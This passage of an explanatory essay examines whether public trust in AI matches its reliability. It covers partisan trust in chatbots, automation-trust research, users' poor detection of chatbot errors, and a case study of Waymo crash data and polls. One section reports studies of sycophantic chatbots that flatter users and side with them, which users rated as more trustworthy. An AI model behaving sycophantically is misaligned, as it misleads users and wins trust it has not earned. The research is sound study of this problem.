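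The payment method can't be applied directly to the Rutgers reversal, because nobody can score the answer to "Will AI act in the public interest?" Payment can also produce answers that look sincere but aren't, since a respondent who thinks the testers are corrupt will guess what the testers would say in order to win the $5. Letting respondents check a few of the chatbot's answers themselves before they guess would help with this second problem.

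The pollster could instead measure behaviour with money at stake. Each respondent gets a tax question worth $10 if answered correctly, and can pass it to the chatbot or to a human adviser. If Democrats say they trust the chatbot much less but choose it just as often, their stated distrust may mostly reflect party loyalty. It may also reflect a concern the choice doesn't test, such as what the company does with their data.

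Americans' answers about elections may reflect more than party loyalty. After the 2026 midterms, 81% of Republican voters were confident that officials had counted their own ballot accurately, but only 44% were confident in the national count of mail ballots. Someone who only wanted to protest would probably have complained about both. Still, voters are more confident about their own ballot when their candidate wins. Among people who voted for the Republican candidate, that confidence rose from 72% after the 2020 loss to 96% after the 2024 win. The share who said officials ran the elections well nationwide rose three times as much, perhaps because people know less about a count in another state than about their own polling place.

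### Estimating the party component

An evaluator can combine these methods to find out how much of the trust in a particular system comes from party loyalty. The example is again a tax chatbot, this time a state government's.

1. Ask the same people, before and after a change of power, how likely the chatbot is to answer a tax question correctly. Classify them by the party they named in the first interview, so that nobody changes group, and include independents.
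2. Record what changed in between, including the model, the staff who check its answers, the rules on data and the error rate.
3. Calculate the party shift. With 400 people from each party in each survey, its margin of error is about 5 points if the samples are separate, and usually less if the same people answer twice.
4. Run an experiment that varies the party and the error rate independently.
5. Pay a random half of the sample for accuracy, to find out how much of the party effect is only talk.

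The fourth step matters most, because real changes of power usually bring other changes with them. Each respondent reads one of four descriptions of the chatbot, chosen at random. It was introduced by a governor from the respondent's own party or from the other one, and independent testers found either 2 or 10 errors in every 100 answers. These invented results show the share who would depend on it:

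| | Own party's governor | Other party's governor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 100 | 64% | 52% |
| 10 errors in 100 | 60% | 36% |

Trust is lower when the governor who introduced the chatbot belongs to the other party, by 12 points for the accurate version and 24 for the inaccurate one, or 18 on average. Making five times as many errors lowers trust by 4 points when the governor is from the respondent's own party and 16 when the governor is from the other, or 10 on average. Party therefore matters more than accuracy here. The 4-point drop should worry the evaluator most, because people barely react to errors when their own side introduced the chatbot, so little of their trust is warranted.

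If trust in the chatbot rises because of party loyalty but the state credits better service, the gain will disappear after the next change of governor while the error rate stays the same. If trust falls because the chatbot has become less reliable but the state dismisses the loss as partisan, independents and the governor's own supporters will start to lose trust too, and a random sample of the chatbot's answers will show more errors than before.

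## What people learn about reliability by using AI

Using a system every day ought to correct impressions that people pick up from the news, advertising or their political party. It does this fairly well when users can see how each task turned out, as operators could in early experiments on automation. Chatbot users often can't see how a task turned out, and in experiments they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

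### Control rooms

In the 1990s, psychologists studied trust in automation with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Operators could run the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Too little heat leaves milk unsafe and too much spoils it, so operators could soon see from the results when something had gone wrong.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, though not always completely, once the fault was gone. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large, constant one. This is reasonable, because an operator can correct for a constant fault, such as a pump that always runs 10% too fast.

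Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components. Newspaper readers, by contrast, blame one state's algorithm for the mistakes of another state's. The operators may have been more discriminating because they could watch each component separately.

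These experiments were small, and not all of their results have been replicated. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the pasteurisation task, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Trust again recovered after faults, but failures had fairly small effects, and the results did not support the original account of how trust develops with experience. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a published version of this work as a failed replication. The finding that trust falls and recovers therefore seems better supported than the findings about the size of the effects or the stages by which trust grows.

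The speed of recovery matters for software. According to Lee and See, the effect of a fault on trust fades exponentially. If T₀ is a person's trust when a system changes and T* is the level that fits the changed system, trust after time t is roughly

T(t) = T* + (T₀ − T*) × e^(−t/τ).

The time constant τ measures how slowly the person learns. After one time constant, 37% of the gap remains, and after three, 5%. Equations of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation. If a chatbot user has a time constant of two months and the developer replaces the model every two months, more than a third of the gap will remain when the next model arrives, so the user's trust will always be based partly on earlier models.

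Trust also affects how much people keep learning. Operators who switched to manual control, like people who give up on chatbots, stopped getting feedback, which may be why their trust didn't always recover fully. An operator who trusts the controller checks it less often and can miss faults. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

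### Calibration is not enough

Lee and See say trust needs resolution and specificity as well as calibration. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes, like the slope that distinguished Northtown from Southtown. *Specificity* is whether people judge each of a system's functions separately, and whether their trust follows changes in capability over time.

Suppose two people use the same chatbot for three tasks and estimate how often it is right:

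| Task | Actual accuracy | Tom's estimate | Ines's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating an email | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| Summarising a contract | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Finding tax deductions | 72% | 85% | 75% |

Both estimates average 85%, which is the chatbot's average accuracy. But if each task requires 80% accuracy to be worth the risk, Tom will rely on the chatbot for tax deductions and Ines won't.

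People can learn from a track record if they see one. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), ordinary people made predictions with help from a model. The researchers told them how accurate the model was and let them observe its accuracy. Both affected how much people trusted the model, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on what they observed. The study predates today's chatbots, and its participants could find out whether the model was right, which chatbot users often can't do.

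### Errors that users don't notice

A user who can't check a chatbot's answers learns only from its obvious errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong and the user notices five of those errors, so it looks 95% accurate. The next version gets 30 wrong, but the errors are more plausible and the user notices only four. It now looks 96% accurate, so the user trusts it more even though it is less reliable.

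*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers without being told which were right. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. For example, if someone rates three right answers at 90, 80 and 60 and two wrong ones at 85 and 50, the right answer has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

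The participants scored about 0.6, slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the participants.

Participants also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This is less worrying because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 55% of these questions right, so a person who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The selection doesn't explain the poor AUC, though, because participants still had plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart.

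In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of its confidence. A developer could therefore raise trust by lengthening its chatbot's explanations, but that extra trust would be unwarranted under the causal test.

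All three models are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, as Mollick found with Fable 5.2. Users therefore won't necessarily get better at judging reliability as models improve.

### Agreeable answers

People also judge a chatbot by whether it takes their side. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, that tested how sycophancy affects trust.

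In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a post about a personal dispute. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and each participant read an AI reply that either agreed with that verdict or defended the writer. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

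| Higher for the agreeable version by | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence and dependability | 6% | 8% |
| Rated quality of its answers | 9% | 9% |
| Intention to use it again | 13% | 13% |

Participants called the agreeable version "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They evidently didn't realise how much the agreeable version was favouring them.

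The second experiment doesn't show that people trusted the less accurate version. The critical version had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done, so it would have been unfair to anyone who had behaved well. The first experiment is better evidence on that point, at least if Reddit's verdicts are a reasonable standard, because people put more trust in a reply that told them what they wanted to hear and contradicted most people's judgement.

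In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured the accuracy of one model under four sets of instructions. On general-knowledge questions with no pressure from a user, all four versions were right 53% to 54% of the time. The researchers then asked different questions and repeatedly challenged the answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most flattering version 9%.

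Another 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. But these questions had no agreed right answer, so participants could not see that the accuracy-first version was better at standing by correct answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that its tone, rather than its disagreement, may have put people off. Changing how a model disagrees might therefore let a developer make it firm without losing users' trust.

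In a separate test, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Approval was again a poor guide to usefulness, although the emails were simple enough that better advice may have made little difference.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings rose as replies went from critical to mildly supportive, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain likewise found that the flattering versions earned no more trust than the default. The default already sided with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral model. Ordinary agreeableness may be a greater danger than open flattery, since users don't recognise it as flattery.

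### Generalising from one task to another

A user who checks an answer still has to decide what it implies about the next task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgments. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

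For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did change their estimates, a computer could partly predict the changes. A wrong answer was more likely to change an estimate than a right one, and when a model failed an easy question, people sharply lowered their estimates of how it would do on harder ones. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux describe a similar habit of assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI.

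These generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better on every measure. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably assume that it can do single-variable calculus too. If the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three types, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The same user gives the first model only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If each right answer gains the user one unit and each error loses nine, the weaker model gains the user 100 units and the stronger one loses 700.

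Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing their answers with the answers people would expect. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best. When people needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched expectations worst, but it scored 0.379 against a best score of 0.392, and a gap that small could be chance. They also estimated people's expectations with a statistical model instead of asking about each answer. The result is a good illustration of the problem but weak evidence that stronger models generally cause it.

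Experience doesn't seem to correct people's assumptions about AI quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. Lee and See describe an older automation study that found the reverse, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The results may differ because people expect more of something called AI than of other automation, or because the tasks were different.

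### Frequent use and understanding

Daily users of AI feel they understand it, but a quiz suggests they know little more than other people. Rutgers found that 82% of Americans who use AI daily say they understand the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. On the quiz, which asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and all adults averaged 48%.

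Since 27% of adults use AI daily, these figures imply that the other 73% scored just under 48% on average, and that about 50% of them claim to understand the basics. Daily users are therefore about 32 percentage points more likely to claim understanding, but they score only a point or two higher. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would average 50%, so many respondents must have been guessing, misinformed or unwilling to commit to an answer.

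Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concluded that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. That may be right, but the survey compares different people at one time, and people who already felt confident about technology may have been more likely to start using AI every day. The quiz also tested knowledge of AI rather than of any model's error rate, so a person could fail it and still know from experience that a particular chatbot is bad at train timetables.

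### Stated uncertainty

If users can't tell which answers are doubtful, the chatbot could flag them. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the chatbot's wording strongly affected participants' confidence in its answers. They were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure".

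The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They did this by keeping only the existing responses in which the wording happened to match, and didn't test a new group of people. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the model's accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone with an alternative, such as Dana, who could stay at home when her weather app marked a forecast "unsure", or a taxpayer who can phone an adviser.

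Stated uncertainty helps only if it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. If a chatbot states 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, users who believe it will trust it too much. Before displaying confidence statements, developers should therefore test them on the tasks people actually use the chatbot for.

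### Checkable sources

A link to a source lets users check an answer instead of judging it by how convincing it sounds. In a roughly comparable case from aviation, Lee and See describe experiments in which pilots had both raw flight information and a display that predicted where aircraft would go. Pilots who knew that the predictions were only partly reliable adjusted their trust and divided their attention sensibly between the display and the raw information. These pilots already had the raw information in front of them, while a chatbot user has to open a link and read the source.

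Whether it is worth checking a chatbot's sources depends on the stakes. If its answers about refunds are wrong 5% of the time and an error costs $200, relying on an unchecked answer costs $10 on average. Spending two minutes on the source makes sense if that catches most errors and the user values the time at about a dollar. Links that nobody opens can do harm if they make answers look better supported, because a link to an irrelevant page looks the same as a link to a good one.

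Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Developers often add them to raise trust, but Visser and colleagues report that experiments testing this have had mixed results, possibly because a good explanation can lower trust by exposing a fault.

### Feedback on past accuracy

Chatbot users lack information that control-room operators had, and a record of past results supplies it. Yin and colleagues' participants used such information when they had it. Lee and See also cite research in which training helped air traffic controllers learn which situations their decision aids handled reliably.

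Taking control for a while can also help. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing the automation's failures. An office could do something similar by having staff answer a few customer questions each week before they see the chatbot's answers.

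A chatbot's accuracy record should be separate for each kind of task and start again when the model changes. A user who reads "Right on 92 of the last 100 questions about refunds and 71 of the last 100 about customs duty" can see where to be careful. An overall figure such as "Right 90% of the time" would leave Tom just as willing to rely on the chatbot for tax deductions. To produce the record, someone other than the user has to mark a random sample of the answers.

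### Testing what users have learned

To find out whether use has taught people anything, an evaluator can take real answers from the chatbot, have experts mark them, and ask users how confident they are in each one. The evaluator should also give a random half of the daily users a record of past accuracy for each task, and wait a month before testing everyone. The results might look like this:

| Group | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers | Difference |
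|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| Daily users without the record | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| Daily users with the record | 84% | 58% | 26 points |

Daily users without the record are 14 points more confident than new users in both right and wrong answers, so they are no better at telling the two apart. The record has helped the other daily users tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison between the two groups of daily users is more reliable than the comparison with new users, because the record was assigned at random, while daily users chose to use the chatbot often.

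A company that looks only at satisfaction or repeat use could mistake the second row for success. The sign of this mistake is that customers act on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. A company worried about over-trust may make the opposite mistake and put a general warning on every answer. Customers will then lose about as much confidence in right answers as in wrong ones, and will start phoning the helpline about questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

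## A worked case: driverless cars

It is much easier to tell whether a driverless taxi has hit somebody than whether a chatbot's tax advice was right. One company publishes its crashes and the miles its cars have driven, and pollsters have asked Americans about such cars for years, so we can compare trust with reliability more closely for driverless cars than for most AI systems. Americans overall are about as wary of the cars as they were in 2023, but support in San Francisco has risen by half.

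### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

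| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the true reduction is very likely at least 85%. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo calls a crash serious only if a police report confirms it, and records the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

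The human benchmark affects these percentages as much as Waymo's driving does. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of those crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

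Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56). But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo reports a 90% reduction in one city and 71% in the other. Someone who read only the percentages might think Waymo's cars drive much better in San Francisco.

### Disputes about the benchmark

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them compare Waymo with human drivers without estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported, though the comparison relies on their judgement. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury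 crashes.

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had only 35% fewer reportable crashes. Waymo had just 25 such crashes there, so the true reduction could be from about 4% to 58%. They also put the human injury crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Adding Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes would raise that rate only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably because they used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

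On the figures least favourable to Waymo, it has 47% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Those figures are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo, including injuries that people merely alleged, and an unadjusted 1.27 for humans. The size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is therefore uncertain, but human drivers there are unlikely to be safer.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo has a good reply. The company says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by the same 82% as injury crashes.

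Empty cars also add traffic. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, argues that more traffic creates the conditions for more crashes, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* article republished in the trade magazine Mass Transit. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefit, but that isn't the right calculation, because the effect depends on which trips Waymo replaces. A Waymo replacing a car trip could drive about five and a half miles for each mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, while one replacing a train journey adds some risk even if it drives only one mile. To settle the question, researchers would have to find out how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

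The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For a city deciding whether to allow the cars, the average is the right benchmark, since drunk drivers are part of the traffic that Waymo would replace. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a lift from a sober friend needs to know how Waymo compares with sober drivers.

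Waymo does not yet publish a comparison with human drivers for deaths. Its cars have driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million they would need, even with no deaths, to show that their death rate is no higher than the national rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles to the end of 2024. But at the local rate, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

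Crash rates also leave out some failures. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at intersections because they couldn't handle them without traffic lights. Residents may worry that a stalled car will block an ambulance, and injury statistics don't measure that risk. A fair reliability claim would be that on city streets without snow, Waymo's cars, with remote help from staff, injure people much less often per mile than average human drivers do. That claim doesn't cover freeways, blocked streets or other companies' cars.

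### Trust across the country

Few Americans believe this claim about driverless cars in general. In YouGov's May survey, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, and 65% thought the opposite. Democrats (9%) and Republicans (8%) were about equally likely to choose the driverless car.

The research company JD Power scores Americans' confidence in self-driving vehicles from 0 to 100. The score was 42 in 2021 and 37 in 2023, and JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts it at 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Over those last two years, the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. It isn't surprising that confidence didn't rise too, because someone can learn what a self-driving car is without learning how often it crashes. Trust was also lower when more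 was at stake, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food but only 31% to carry children. JD Power surveyed only vehicle owners, which left out people without cars, who may have the most use for a taxi.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes was 63% in 2017 and more than 70% in 2019 (Automotive Fleet, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). It rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 (Carlist, *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*), then fell from 66% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). The 2025 survey covered 888 drivers (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). If the 2024 sample was about as large, the 5-point drop is within the margin of error of around 6 points, so fear may not have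 fallen.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* used probability samples of about 2,000 people a year. Respondents watched a video about levels of automation before answering. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays in charge. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo, drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car could do so anywhere. Over the period, drivers' trust in Level 2 rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 and their comfort with fully automated taxis fell.

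The Foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred Level 4, 57% later chose a lower level, while almost half of those who first chose no automation later chose a higher one. If people answer a little differently each time, those who start at either end will tend to move toward the middle, so the trend in the whole sample is better evidence of how trust changed.

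Americans may since have begun to warm to the cars, as *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. For example, someone might think badly of a company for replacing taxi drivers and still ride in its taxis.

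### San Francisco

The advocacy group GrowSF asked San Francisco voters whether they supported allowing driverless cars to carry passengers in the city. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. With 802 voters in the second poll, sampling error can't explain a change that large.

In a 2026 *Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% called them a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's earlier poll found 67% support, but it didn't offer "mixed" as an answer. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls. Support therefore seems to have held up after the December power cuts, although GrowSF asked whether to allow the cars and the *Chronicle* asked whether they were good.

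GrowSF also asked supporters for their reasons. About 30% of them, or about 20% of all voters, said the cars were safer than human driving, and another 16% of supporters said they were safer than ride-shares. "Safer" may not always refer to crashes. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*, a 2026 survey of Los Angeles County, found that 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a driverless taxi, compared with 13% in an Uber or Lyft. A woman who trusts a Waymo because it has no driver to harass her has a good reason, but that reason doesn't depend on the car's crash rate.

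### What happened to Cruise

GrowSF's first poll came just before the most notorious driverless-taxi accident. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car dragged her, probably adding to her injuries, and the company failed to report the crash fully to the federal safety regulator. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were each enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the company's programme.

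They cite no polls from those months, and GrowSF had none between 2023 and 2025, so this evidence doesn't show how far trust fell or how quickly it recovered. But the accident didn't turn San Francisco against driverless cars permanently. The incomplete report was a separate reason for distrust that didn't apply to Waymo's crash data.

Cruise may have been more dangerous than Waymo, but the crash data aren't enough to prove it. Cruise's driverless cars had at least 29 reportable crashes in San Francisco in 2023, compared with Waymo's six, but Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that the car was or might have been the main cause in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, residents had far more Cruise crashes to hear about, and after Cruise left San Francisco, "driverless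 cars" there no longer included Cruise's.

### Whether a ride changes minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In a survey of 8,567 adults in early 2026, 72% of those who had taken a ride would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who hadn't (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). On a stricter measure, 40% of past riders and 5% of other people would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

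But, as with users of Claude, people who choose to ride may already have been comfortable with driverless cars. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had taken a ride, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. This *self-selection* could produce the whole difference in comfort between riders and everyone else. For example, if 250 of 1,000 people are comfortable, and 50 of them take a ride along with 20 of the other 750, then 71% of riders will be comfortable (50 of 70), compared with 22% of everyone else (200 of 930), even if nobody changes their mind. Those percentages are almost exactly the ones in the survey.

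An experiment could remove self-selection by giving free rides at random. A researcher recruits 4,000 people who have never ridden and sends vouchers to half of them. Three months later, the results might be:

| Group | Have taken a ride | Comfortable riding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 40% | 36% |
| No voucher | 10% | 30% |

The researcher must compare everyone who got a voucher, including the people who threw theirs away, with everyone who didn't, because people chose whether to use their vouchers. The vouchers led an extra 30% of people to ride and made an extra 6% comfortable. If the vouchers affected comfort only through the rides, riding made 6/30, or 20%, of those extra riders comfortable. That effect would be real but much smaller than the 51-point gap in the survey.

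Even then, the new trust would have little to do with crash risk. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a passenger taking five-mile rides would be in an injury crash about once every 300,000 rides, compared with about once every 53,000 at the human benchmark of 3.77. Nobody rides often enough to notice the difference. A pleasant trip shows that the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but a much more dangerous car could do both.

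### Why San Francisco differs from the country

YouGov's national survey found that 31% of respondents supported driverless taxis in their own city or town and 51% opposed them. On a similar question, 67% of San Franciscans were in favor and 29% were opposed. San Francisco has many well-educated, highly paid residents, who tend to like the cars more. That might explain part of the gap between the city and the nation, but it can't explain the 23-point rise in the city's support in two years, because its population didn't change that much.

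*Exposure* is a better candidate. Mileage figures in Teoh and colleagues' study imply that on ordinary roads in 2024, Waymo drove one mile for every 780 that people drove in the Bay Area and one for every 9,100 in Los Angeles. USC Schaeffer found that only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless taxi and only 9% considered such cars safe from accidents. That was the lowest share for any form of transport, though Uber and Lyft's 12% was too close to be clearly different. Los Angeles therefore shows that a launch doesn't quickly win the public's trust in a county where most people rarely see the cars, but it doesn't show what heavy exposure would do.

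Word of mouth could spread the effect beyond passengers. The voucher experiment could measure this if each participant named three friends before the draw. If friends of voucher holders later trusted the cars more than friends of other participants did, conversation would be the likely reason. Most Americans have few friends who have ridden in a Waymo, so they depend more on news reports. Those tend to cover failures, and negative asymmetry would increase their effect on trust.

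Cruise's departure also fits the timing. Cruise withdrew nationwide, but San Franciscans had its cars on their own streets and could notice the change. Local politics fits less well, because these polls don't show that politics changed when support rose. According to Mass Transit, unions representing ride-hail drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter rules, and opinion follows ideology, with 54% of moderates calling the cars a good thing and 10% a bad one, compared with 25% and 30% of progressives.

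Exposure and Cruise's departure are the most plausible explanations, and a poll in Phoenix could help separate them. Waymo drove almost as large a share of the miles in Phoenix in 2024 as in San Francisco, one for every 950, but Cruise had only one reportable driverless crash there. If Phoenix supports the cars about as strongly as San Francisco does, exposure is probably the main cause. If its support is closer to that of the rest of the country, something particular to San Francisco matters more.

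### Waymo and Tesla

A person who doubts that "driverless cars" are safe isn't necessarily wrong about Waymo, because the phrase also brings to mind other companies, such as Tesla, whose Autopilot is a Level 2 system that needs an attentive driver. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in 2023, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. They trusted driver assistance too much, while most drivers feared cars that could drive themselves.

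Drivers in the AAA Foundation's surveys rated Level 2 and Level 4 differently when a video explained the levels, but that doesn't show they could match the levels to companies. To test whether people distinguish between companies, a pollster could randomly split a sample into three groups and ask one how safe they would feel in "a driverless car", another in "a Waymo" and the third in "a driverless Tesla". If all three got the same rating, people would probably be judging the whole category. The pollster could also track trust in both companies before and after one has a serious accident, as with the chatbots that shared a model or only looked alike.

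Even a well-informed person couldn't rank all the operators by safety, because companies other than Waymo publish very limited mileage figures or none, as Teoh and colleagues report. It would therefore be reasonable to trust Waymo more because outsiders can check its record, but not to conclude that every rival is more dangerous.

### Whether San Francisco's trust is warranted

San Franciscans' support for driverless cars fits Waymo's record better than most Americans' fears do, but for their trust to be warranted, it would have to fall if the cars got worse. Researchers could test this by showing a sample of San Francisco voters an invented report, presented as independent, on next year's crashes. A random half would read that the cars had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the other half would read that they had 3. After the voters said whether they supported the cars, the researchers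 would tell them that the report was invented. If 67% of the first group and 64% of the second supported the cars, the crash rate would explain very little of the support.

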